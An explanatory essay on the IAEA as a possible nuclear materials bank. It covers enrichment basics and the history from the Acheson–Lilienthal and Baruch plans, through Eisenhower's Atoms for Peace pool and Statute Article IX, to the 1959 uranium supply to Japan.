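# The IAEA as a nuclear materials bank, from Article IX to the LEU Bank in Kazakhstan

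## Reactor fuel, bomb material and what a fuel bank would hold

A nuclear fuel bank is a reserve of enriched uranium that a state can buy from if its usual suppliers fail to deliver. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons, has kept such a reserve in Kazakhstan since 2019. Its founding treaty, the Statute, allows it to hold and distribute nuclear material on a much larger scale. The argument for a bank is that a state with a secure fuel supply has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which can produce uranium for bombs as well as for reactors.

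### From the mine to the reactor

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. The heat in a reactor comes mainly from splitting uranium-235, and most power reactors need fuel that contains 3 to 5% of it. Uranium enriched to less than 20% uranium-235 is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons usually contain uranium enriched to about 90%.

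Mining companies either dig out the ore or dissolve the uranium underground and pump up the solution. They sell the uranium as yellowcake, a powder of uranium oxide. Because enrichment works on a gas, a conversion plant first combines the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which turns to gas at a fairly low temperature. The enrichment plant splits this gas into a product richer in uranium-235 and a larger remainder, called tails, that has lost most of its uranium-235. A fabrication plant then makes the product into fuel.

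According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, a large 1,000-megawatt (electric) reactor running for a year without a break typically needs 24.3 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5%, which is made from 211 tonnes of natural uranium. Real reactors stop for refuelling, and newer designs get more energy from each tonne, so 20 tonnes a year is a fair round figure.

A reserve of LEU belongs between enrichment and fabrication, because until fabrication one supplier's uranium can replace another's if the enrichment level is right. Maden explains in *A guide* that manufacturers design fuel assemblies for particular types of reactor, so a store of finished fuel would suit only the few reactors it was made for. UF6 also keeps well. It is a waxy solid at room temperature and does not deteriorate in its steel cylinders, according to the IAEA's *What is Low Enriched Uranium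 (LEU) and how it is stored*. The standard cylinder holds 1.54 tonnes of uranium, so a yearly reload of 20 tonnes fills thirteen of them.

Reactors cannot use the UF6 in those cylinders directly because it does not withstand the heat and pressure inside a reactor. A fabricator has to heat it back into a gas, convert it into uranium dioxide powder, press the powder into pellets about a centimetre across and bake them at over 1,400°C. The fabricator then loads the pellets into long metal tubes and combines the tubes into assemblies. Four companies dominate this business for light water reactors, the most common type, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel and its Fabrication*, and Maden notes that most of the main fabricators also sell reactors or belong to firms that do. A state that draws on a fuel bank therefore still needs a fabricator willing to serve it, and the bank's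 uranium is of little use if the dispute that cut off the state's supply has also cut off its fabricator.

### Why the same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material

All enrichment plants now in operation use gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins a tall, narrow rotor in a vacuum, at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute in European models. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 gather towards the wall and the lighter ones near the centre, and the machine draws off the two fractions at opposite ends. One pass enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many machines into a cascade, in which each stage feeds its enriched gas to the next.

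Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The unit has to describe the machine independently of the gas that happens to be in it, and Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, show how a "value function" achieves this. For uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235, the value of one kilogram is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either pure isotope, so tails with hardly any uranium-235 also have a high value. The separative work in a job is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

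SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, w and f are their uranium-235 fractions. Since no uranium is lost during enrichment, F = P(p − w)/(f − w) and W = F − P.

The operator chooses the tails level. A lower level saves uranium but takes more work, so an SWU figure means little unless the tails level is given. With tails of 0.25% and natural uranium at 0.711%, the values are 5.959 for the tails, 4.869 for the feed and 2.780 for fuel at 4.5%. One kilogram of that fuel requires 9.22 kg of feed and leaves 8.22 kg of tails, so the work is 2.780 + (8.22 × 5.959) − (9.22 × 4.869), or about 6.87 SWU. Twenty tonnes of fuel take about 137,000 SWU, close to the 140,000 that the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives for a large reactor's yearly fuel.

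The same formula applies to bomb material. For weapons, the IAEA defines a significant quantity of HEU as 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium metal at 90% enrichment.

| Job, with tails of 0.25% | Feed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes of 4.5% fuel from natural uranium | 184 tonnes | about 137,000 SWU |
| 27.8 kg of 90% HEU from natural uranium | 5.4 tonnes | about 5,800 SWU |
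| 27.8 kg of 90% HEU from 4.5% LEU | 0.59 tonnes | about 1,750 SWU |

Counting only the enrichment work, a plant that can fuel one reactor can produce the uranium for a bomb in about fifteen days. If it starts from its own reactor fuel, this takes less than five days, because only 30% of the work remains.

Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 4.5% uranium-235 takes more work than enriching it from 4.5 to 90%. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 4.5% contains 21. Making reactor fuel therefore removes some 85% of the unwanted atoms, which leaves far less material to process on the way to 90%.

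Barzashka and Oelrich reach a similar result from other assumptions. Their reactor uses fuel enriched to 3.3%, which takes 109,000 SWU a year to produce with tails of 0.3%. An enrichment plant of that size could instead make enough HEU for 20 bombs a year from natural uranium, or for 52 if its operator fed it with LEU. An operator in a hurry who accepted wasteful tails of 1.2% could make enough for 85. The operator would not need a new kind of machine, since LEU can go back through centrifuges in batches.

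A small plant is enough to make material for a bomb. European centrifuges each deliver 40 to 100 SWU a year, so between 17 and 44 of them could enrich LEU into one bomb's worth of HEU in a year, while a reactor's yearly fuel requires at least 1,400. Proportionally more would be needed if the machines were less capable. Electricity use would also do little to reveal such a plant. At the 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU usual for modern plants, even the full 5,800 SWU spread over a year draws only about 33 kilowatts.

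Four commercial enrichment companies produce more than 95% of the world's separative work, according to the World Nuclear University (2025). They are Russia's Rosatom, the British-Dutch-German Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano. Most states with reactors buy from these companies, and a political dispute with one or two of the suppliers' governments can quickly reduce their options.

### Plutonium from spent fuel

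Bomb material can come from enriching uranium or from running a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in reactor fuel captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. About half of this plutonium splits inside the reactor and adds to its heat. The rest makes up about 1% of the spent fuel. The reactor in the World Nuclear Association's example leaves well over 200 kg of plutonium in its spent fuel each year.

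Plutonium can be extracted from spent fuel chemically, without separating isotopes, because it is a different element from uranium. A reprocessing plant cuts up the fuel rods, dissolves them in acid and extracts the uranium and plutonium from the waste. Some countries do this to make new fuel from a mixture of the two oxides. The intense radiation of spent fuel makes the plutonium in it hard to handle, and separating the plutonium removes that protection.

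An LEU bank does not directly affect the plutonium route to a bomb. Its fuel will contain plutonium after a few years in a reactor, no matter who enriched the uranium, but a state must be able to reprocess the spent fuel to separate that plutonium for a weapon.

### Safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Plant operators record what enters, leaves and remains, and take a physical inventory from time to time. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, attach seals, review surveillance recordings and take environmental samples. In a plant that handles gas or powder, the records and the measured stock never agree exactly, so inspectors must judge whether measurement error can account for the difference.

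The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) sets a "significant quantity" for each type of nuclear material, the approximate amount that, if missing, means the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The agency combines this amount with an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
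|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a compound |
| HEU, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a compound |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| LEU | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These times are a strong reason for a fuel bank to deal in LEU. If a state seized or diverted the LEU, other governments would have months to react, compared with days or weeks for separated plutonium or HEU.

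A significant quantity is best understood as a planning figure for inspectors, since a skilled designer may need less material. For LEU the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, which at 4.5% enrichment means about 1.7 tonnes of LEU, slightly more than one shipping cylinder. But the calculation above needed 0.59 tonnes to yield 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. The plutonium figure is also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg where the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers it already chronically underfunded.

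The duty to accept safeguards comes mostly from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Article III obliges each party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. It also forbids any party to supply such a state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process or produce it, unless safeguards apply to the material. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on specified items, and the five nuclear-weapon states accept them only on facilities they have volunteered.

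Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, as long as they keep their promises about weapons. The parties also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The article does not mention enrichment, so a state can argue that the treaty allows it to build centrifuges, place them under safeguards and accumulate LEU. Once it has accumulated LEU, it has done 70% of the work needed to produce bomb-grade uranium. Inspectors can report a diversion and may deter one, but they cannot physically stop it. Fuel guarantees are meant to address the problem earlier, by making the centrifuges seem unnecessary.

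### Five roles for an international agency

An agency can give such a guarantee in several ways, which differ in who owns the uranium, who stores it and who decides where it goes.

As an owner, the agency has title to the material or to the plants that make it. If it owned every enrichment plant, there would be no national plants to worry about. The IAEA Statute goes some way in this direction by allowing the agency to acquire or build its own facilities when those otherwise available are inadequate or come on unsatisfactory terms.

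A custodian guards material that still belongs to someone else. The Statute also provides for this role. Under certain agreements, the agency can require a state to deposit any plutonium it has separated beyond its immediate peaceful needs, and must return it promptly when the state has a peaceful use for it under safeguards. The state still owns the plutonium but can no longer stockpile it at home.

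In a bank, or pool, the agency itself holds material from its members and issues it to others. Contributors give up more control than they would to a custodian, because under the Statute they can neither require the agency to store their uranium separately nor choose the project that receives it.

A clearing house receives a request for material, looks for a state willing to supply it and arranges the transfer. The supplier keeps the material until delivery, so the clearing house needs no warehouse. This arrangement is cheap and requires little of anyone, but the agency has nothing to send if no supplier comes forward.

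A guarantor of last resort promises to step in when the market and every other arrangement have failed. It may back the promise with its own stock or with commitments from others. The IAEA has approved both kinds of scheme, including a British-led one that relies on governments not interrupting commercial enrichment contracts. It matters a great deal to the buyer who decides that the other arrangements have failed.

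One arrangement can combine several of these roles. In Kazakhstan the IAEA owns the uranium and sells it only as a last resort, while a local company looks after the cylinders.

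## Plans for international ownership and the Atoms for Peace pool, 1946 to 1953

Under the first plan for an international nuclear agency, the agency would have owned nuclear materials. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US government needed a proposal to put to it. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority in Tennessee, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory. The consultants presented *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in March. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

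### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants started with the idea that most people who thought about the problem in 1946 had, a treaty banning atomic weapons with inspectors to check that states obeyed it, and unanimously gave it up. The same plants can serve reactors and bombs, so under a ban on weapons alone, an inspector who found a state enriching uranium would have found nothing illegal and would still have had to work out what the state meant to do with the product.

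Inspection posed large practical difficulties. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, the type then used for enrichment, would take 300 inspectors. They would have to question employees of every rank, keep track of where scientists worked, and understand the plant as well as its operators did. Barnard and colleagues doubted that people of that ability would want to spend their careers looking for signs of bad faith. Inspectors would also fall behind the science and be unable to search intelligently for factories that used principles unknown to them.

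The consultants gave more weight to rivalry between states. If every government is allowed to run plants that could make bomb material, each has reason to suspect the others, and that suspicion is a motive for starting a secret programme.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed giving an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations the sole right to mine uranium, enrich it and produce plutonium. It would be illegal for anyone else to open a uranium mine or build an enrichment plant, whatever their stated purpose, and other states could treat either as a "red light" without waiting for evidence of misuse. Inspectors would only have to establish that the mine or plant existed. The authority would also do its own research and build its own reactors, which would attract able engineers and teach them what to look for.

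This reasoning works well for plants that are hard to hide. The consultants thought that a secret programme running from the mine to the bomb would be too vast to conceal. Their confidence rested partly on the enrichment plants of the day at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were enormous and used huge amounts of power. They expected enrichment to remain like this but admitted that it was "not a law of nature". They were right to be cautious, because small centrifuge plants can now enrich uranium. An authority of this kind would therefore have to rely much more on its control of the ore today.

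### The line between dangerous and safe work

The consultants did not want the authority to run the whole industry, so they divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the main problems in making a bomb: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were all classed as dangerous. States and companies could use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and eventually operate some power reactors, with licences where necessary.

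The authority would lease out the fuel for these reactors but keep title to it, and the lease would give the authority's staff a right to visit. The fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with a substance that made it unfit for bombs unless a fairly complex plant removed the additive. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 has this effect, so LEU is in practice a denatured material. The consultants estimated that a state would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from the diverted fuel of one power reactor.

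General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered a group of its scientists to assess how much safety denaturing provided, according to the State Department's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The report's consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move and wanted the proposed international authority to keep redrawing it. The power reactor they considered safe contained no additional uranium or thorium that could turn into new bomb material. Today's LEU-fuelled reactors would fail that test because they produce plutonium.

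The consultants expected the authority, rather than states, to produce about half of the world's atomic electricity, because the fuel for safe reactors had to come from dangerous ones, which would generate power as a by-product.

### Spreading the plants and handing over control

In 1946 all the plants making bomb material for the United States stood on its own territory, so other states had to trust American intentions or build their own plants. The authority would instead distribute its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. Barnard and colleagues did not think United Nations guards could hold a plant against the host country's army. But if a government seized one, everyone would know, and other states could respond using similar plants within their own borders.

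The protection therefore came from a balance of capability. The drawback was that the authority would build bomb-capable plants in countries that had none. Such a country might need several years to make a bomb from nothing. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, estimated that a country that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

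In the transition, the authority would first survey the world's uranium and bring it under control, then take over production plants, and deal with explosives last. The United States would release its knowledge in the same order, keeping the design of the bomb until the end, and would still have the plants on its soil if the plan collapsed halfway. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year in a five-year programme. It also stated that the United States need not stop making bombs when the plan was proposed, or even when the authority began work.

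The consultants considered the schedule prudent, and it made the plan easier to defend in Washington. But it would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign geologists to its territory while the United States, then the only nuclear power, kept its arsenal and perhaps enlarged it.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet answer

Baruch presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept most of the consultants' design, though he spoke of "managerial control or ownership" where they had stressed ownership. His main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. He argued that the five permanent members of the Security Council must not be able to veto these penalties, because a violator might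 have a bomb before the debate was over. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls and penalties were in operation.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded five days later by proposing that disarmament come before controls. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (1997), his plan was for a convention to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and for states to destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. The commission would then turn to controls. Only the United States had such weapons, so it would have had to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Gromyko accepted that the Security Council might impose sanctions on violators, but the Soviet Union could veto them. He also considered inspection greatly overrated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*,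 a newspaper report of a private meeting that July.

The Soviet position on inspection later shifted. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow in October that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Drawing on cables in Stalin's personal archive, the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that in November he approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Under a fuller Soviet proposal in June 1947, states would report on their own nuclear programmes and accept inspection of them. Fischer compares this arrangement to the one the NPT introduced twenty years later, though the Soviet proposal also covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as inadequate, for much the same reasons the consultants had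 given against inspection in 1946.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The plan was still blocked, because it also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission kept meeting until 1949 without result.

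The plan would probably have failed even without the dispute over the veto, which was the most visible cause of its failure. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The American government was not ready to give up its own weapons soon either. It feared Soviet troops in Europe while American forces were demobilising, according to OSTI's *international control*, a page in the US Energy Department's history of the bomb project. At the end of July 1946, soon after the talks began, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which forbade sharing even industrial nuclear information until effective safeguards existed. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first, and neither the consultants nor Baruch had found a sequence of steps that would keep both safe throughout.

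### Eisenhower's pool

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953. By then, both it and the United States had produced bomb material for years without outside accounting. According to Fischer, American officials concluded that it was too late to verify that neither country had a hidden stock. Plans that depended on a complete inventory were therefore no longer workable.

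Dwight Eisenhower, who became US president in January 1953, wanted a plan that could begin without an agreed system of worldwide inspection and control. In *Atoms for Peace*, his address to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, jointly contribute natural uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would store and guard this "bank", with special protection against surprise seizure. Its more important task would be to allocate the material for peaceful uses in agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity generation in regions short of power.

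The first contributions would be small, but Eisenhower saw a great advantage in starting the pool before countries agreed on a worldwide inspection system. The agency could weigh a deposit of fifty kilograms, for example, without anyone learning how much material the government had left. Nobody could therefore tell from the deposits whether the remaining stockpile was shrinking.

### The arithmetic of equal withdrawals

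Eisenhower told the assembly that he wanted to begin reducing the destructive power of the world's stockpiles. In a private memorandum of 10 September 1953, however, his national security adviser, Robert Cutler, had described a plan in which both sides would contribute equally, in an amount that the United States could spare and the Soviet Union would find hard to match.

Suppose, using invented figures, the United States has 1,000 units of bomb material, the Soviet Union has 100, and a knock-out attack by either side would take 80.

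| Contributions | US stock left | Soviet stock left | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| 40 units each | 960 | 60 | 16 to 1 |
| 120 from the US, 40 from the Soviet Union | 880 | 60 | about 15 to 1 |

Equal withdrawals take 4% of the American stock and 40% of the Soviet stock, leaving the Soviet Union below the level needed for a knock-out attack. Because the American stock here is ten times the Soviet one, the United States improves its relative position as long as it gives less than ten times the Soviet amount. Eisenhower made the same point in his diary two days after the speech, writing that the United States could contribute two or three times the Soviet amount and still improve its relative position.

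The table leaves out production, which the proposal did not restrict. If the Soviet Union in this example made 50 units a year and gave away 40, its stock would grow by 10 a year and never fall below the threshold. Contributions could reduce a stockpile only if they exceeded the contributor's production, and the side with the smaller stock had less reason to give that much.

Fischer bases his main criticism on this lack of motive. He calls the pool a "technical fix" and argues that no such device could make the two powers shrink their arsenals before they had made the political decision to do so. The Soviet Union would not part with a significant share of its scarce material, and it later pledged the agency 50 kg of uranium-235, while the United States pledged 5,000 kg. Fischer adds that within a decade, scarcity of HEU no longer held back the arms race.

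The American record under Eisenhower supports him. By Fischer's count, the US arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, while the Soviet arsenal grew from 50 to 1,700. The ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 24 to 1 to 11 to 1, whereas the pool would have raised it. Both arsenals also became far larger than a knock-out attack required. In 1952 and 1953, a panel chaired by Oppenheimer had worried about a Soviet force able to destroy 100 key industrial targets.

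American officials were also inconsistent about whether the agency's purpose was arms control. On 1 May 1954, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, gave his Soviet counterpart Vyacheslav Molotov a note denying that the agency was "intended as a measure for the control of atomic weapons". Yet two years later Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the conference on the agency's Statute that he hoped it would divert important amounts of material from bomb arsenals. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) quote both statements in *Atoms for Peace*.

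### Molotov's objection

Molotov warned Dulles that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, who advised Dulles on atomic affairs, later wrote that he had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was right.

Eisenhower's pool could have spread bomb material in two ways. First, he had not limited it to LEU, so the agency might hand out uranium that could be used in a bomb almost immediately. The United States later supplied fuel enriched to 90% for a research reactor in South Africa, whereas the Soviet Union sent its clients only LEU. Second, states could extract plutonium from the spent fuel. The 1946 plan would have reserved reprocessing plants for the international authority, but Eisenhower's speech left states free to build them.

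Fischer gives the usual defence of Atoms for Peace, that secrecy could delay the spread of nuclear technology but not stop it, so it was better for the United States to help other countries under controls than to watch them proceed without any. This is a good argument against the McMahon Act, which had not prevented either the Soviet or the British bomb. It only partly answers Molotov, who could accept that other countries would eventually learn the technology and still object to giving them material and reactors sooner. Much depended on how strict the controls would be, and Eisenhower had treated the absence of an agreed inspection system as an advantage in his speech.

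### From owning the plants to holding donations

Three weeks after the speech, Robert Bowie, the State Department's director of policy planning, wrote a memorandum that shows how the two plans differed. Bowie (1953) wrote in *Atomic Control Plan* that complete control had to cover the production, storage and use of atomic material. Eisenhower's agency would store donated material and direct it to peaceful uses, but it would have no power over production or over any material the donors kept.

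| | Ownership plans, 1946 | Atoms for Peace pool, 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and enrichment plants | The international authority owns or manages them | States and companies keep them |
| Material in the agency's hands | The world's entire supply | Whatever governments donate |
| A new national enrichment plant | Illegal, and a signal of danger | Permitted |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at a later stage | Governments decide for themselves |
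| Punishment of violators | Sanctions without a veto, in Baruch's version | None proposed |

Eisenhower later proposed a halt to the production of bomb material, separately from the Atoms for Peace pool. According to Burr (2010), he was the first president to propose such a halt.

The change also limited what an international fuel supply could achieve. Under the 1946 plan, states would have had to lease reactor fuel from the authority, because nobody else could lawfully make it. The agency proposed in 1953 would have to compete with national suppliers and with states that wanted to enrich uranium themselves, and it would have only the material that governments chose to give it.

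## What Article IX provides and why states bypassed it, 1954 to 1970

Eisenhower's pool could shrink the two large stockpiles only if the Soviet Union also contributed to it. In March 1954 the State Department gave the Soviet ambassador in Washington an outline of a statute for the new agency. Moscow insisted that governments renounce nuclear weapons first, and on 1 May the United States replied that it would create the agency with or without Soviet help.

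A pool without Soviet uranium would only have moved American, and perhaps British, material into an international store. On 5 November 1954 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the agency might work better as a clearing house than as a pool.

Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet delegate, asked what this meant, because he suspected that the agency could veto transfers between states. Bechhoefer and Stein recount that Lodge answered that the agency would control only material set aside for its own projects, and any state could supply any other without the agency's consent. The final Statute follows the same principle.

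On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union reversed its position, joining the negotiations and promising the agency 50 kg of fissionable material. The United States partly returned to the idea of a pool. By then eight Western and uranium-producing states had nearly finished a draft, under which the agency would buy and resell nuclear fuel and equipment much like a trading company. A group of twelve, now including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, revised the draft in early 1956. A conference of 82 states approved the Statute that October, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957.

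Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked for the American negotiators, concluded that the Statute clearly allowed the agency to be a bank and was written in the expectation that it would become one. They also concluded that the agency could act as a clearing house. Under Article IX, the bank depends heavily on its donors.

### Article IX, paragraph by paragraph

Article IX covers special fissionable material (plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) and source material (natural or depleted uranium and thorium).

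Under Article IX.A of the IAEA Statute, members may offer the agency special fissionable material in any quantity they think advisable, on terms agreed with the agency. The member can choose to store the material itself or, if the agency consents, in an agency depot.

Paragraph B lets members offer source material too, but the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, decides how much to accept. Paragraph A gives the Board no such power. The South African delegate explained at the 1956 conference that a right to refuse bomb-usable material would defeat the agency's disarmament purpose. That argument did not apply to natural uranium, and Bechhoefer and Stein thought that without paragraph B the agency might be overwhelmed with surplus stocks.

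Paragraph C only obliges each member to notify the agency of what it is prepared to supply "in conformity with its laws", so a member can offer nothing if it has no material to spare or does not want to supply any. Paragraph E lets a member change its offer later if the Board approves.

Under paragraph F, a new member sends its first notification within three months and later ones by 1 November each year. Each offer covers one calendar year unless the Board decides otherwise. Bechhoefer and Stein called the one-year period somewhat unrealistic, since a reactor needs fuel for its whole life. American agreements with individual countries generally promised fuel for at least five years.

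Under Paragraph D, a member that has offered material must deliver it without delay, when the agency asks, to whichever member the agency names. The agency can request material for itself only in quantities "really necessary" for operations and research in its own facilities. Bechhoefer and Stein describe "really" as bad English, inserted at Soviet insistence to stress that the need must be immediate. The agency therefore cannot call in pledged uranium to build up a reserve. It can hold a stock only if donors choose to store material with it.

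Under paragraph G, the agency specifies the place and method of delivery, checks the quantities and reports them to members. Paragraph H makes the agency responsible for protecting the materials it holds against weather, theft, sabotage and seizure by force. It must also spread special fissionable material so that no country or region has a large concentration. Bechhoefer and Stein considered Vienna, the planned headquarters, a poor place for a depot and suggested an island, where the staff could dump the material into the sea if someone tried to seize it.

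Paragraph I of Article IX requires the agency to acquire storage facilities, physical protection, laboratories and staff housing "as soon as practicable". The negotiators took this seriously enough to specify, in the article on personnel, that "staff" includes guards.

Finally, paragraph J gives the Board control over how the material is used and bars donors from insisting that it go to a particular project or be stored separately. Every contribution was to be available to every approved project. Bechhoefer and Stein noted that a donor cannot demand an earmark, but nothing clearly stops the agency from agreeing to one. They left open whether the agency could accept a condition that excluded a region or a type of project.

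Article IX does not require members to contribute anything or to trade through the agency. A state that joins commits to little more than paying its share of the administrative budget, and it accepts safeguards only when it receives the agency's help or asks for them. Article IX is still in force, and the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints it with the rest of the Statute.

### How the agency was to pay for uranium

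Article XIII requires the agency to reimburse members for what they supply unless the two sides agree otherwise. Under Article XIV, all members share the administrative expenses, which include safeguards and the cost of storing special fissionable material when no customer pays for it, so all of them would have helped pay to guard uranium withdrawn from weapons stockpiles.

The Board was to set a scale of charges for materials and services, including uniform fees for storage and handling, so that customers covered the rest of the agency's costs. The money would go into a separate fund for paying suppliers. Any surplus and any voluntary contributions would go into a general fund, which the Board could spend with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members.

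These rules made it hard for the agency to compete. If its price included handling and part of the cost of inspection, a buyer could pay less by going to a supplier government that absorbed those costs. The United States also paid its partners for the plutonium recovered from their spent fuel, which lowered the net price of American fuel. The agency could not offer such payments until it had a profitable peaceful use for plutonium. Bechhoefer and Stein suggested that donors sell to the agency below cost, which would have made the bank depend on a subsidy as well as on donated supplies.

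### What members offered and what moved

On the last day of the 1956 conference, Strauss, of the US Atomic Energy Commission, read out a message from Eisenhower promising the agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235. This would come out of the 20,000 kg the United States had set aside in February for peaceful use by friendly nations. The United States would also match whatever all other members supplied on comparable terms before 1 July 1960. Britain had offered 20 kg of fissionable material in November 1954.

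The table counts all these offers as uranium-235 and converts them into modern reactor fuel at 4.5% enrichment.

| Offer | Uranium-235 | As 4.5% fuel |
|---|---|---|
| United States, fixed amount | 5,000 kg | 111 tonnes |
| Soviet Union | 50 kg | 1.1 tonnes |
| United Kingdom | 20 kg | 0.4 tonnes |
| United States, matching the Soviet and British offers | 70 kg | 1.6 tonnes |

Together, these offers would fuel one large modern reactor for five to six years. Almost 99% of the material was American, so the bank would in practice have distributed one country's uranium. The Soviet offer would not have filled one standard cylinder. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) offered source material.

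The United States promised to deliver the material as approved projects needed it, so the uranium would stay in American hands until then. Paragraph A allowed this, but it meant that even the largest pledge in the agency's history created no international stock.

Apart from minute quantities, none of the material on offer reached Vienna. The agency built no depot, recruited no guards and never drew up the scale of charges. The general fund, which was meant to collect trading surpluses, became a channel for voluntary contributions to technical assistance. In the 1960s the agency arranged some reactor fuel under Article XI, the Statute's procedure for approving individual projects, but the fuel went directly from supplier to user.

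### Three tonnes of uranium for Japan

Japan provided the first real test of the agency's role as a supplier in 1958, when it asked the agency for natural uranium for JRR-3, a research reactor planned at Tokai with a thermal output of 10 megawatts. JRR-3 was the first reactor that Japan had developed itself. The request covered about half of the uranium the reactor needed.

The Board took up the request in October 1958. Most governments welcomed it, but it meant they had to decide what safeguards the agency would apply. States that favoured inspection clashed with those that opposed it. On 24 March 1959 the agency signed contracts with Canada and Japan, which it published in *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1959).

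Under the first contract, Canada gave the agency between 3,000 and 3,200 kg of natural uranium metal, waiving the reimbursement that Article XIII would normally have provided. Under the second, the agency sold the metal to Japan for US$35.50 per kilogram, or between $106,500 and $113,600 in all.

The whole order came as about fifteen forged billets of the metal, each 50 cm long and 15 cm square. Impurities that absorb neutrons can stop a natural-uranium reactor from working, so the contract limited boron, for example, to 0.2 parts per million in any billet. Canada would take samples from every ingot, the agency would have them analysed, and Japan could send observers and run its own tests. If the results differed, two British laboratories would act as umpires. The agency capped its liability at the price Japan had paid, minus handling costs.

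The agency was the legal owner and seller of this uranium, but it worked as a clearing house, and the metal did not have to pass through Vienna. Once Canada handed over the documents of title, the agency had four days to arrange collection. Japan likewise had four days after paying to collect the metal, at a place in Canada that Japan had chosen.

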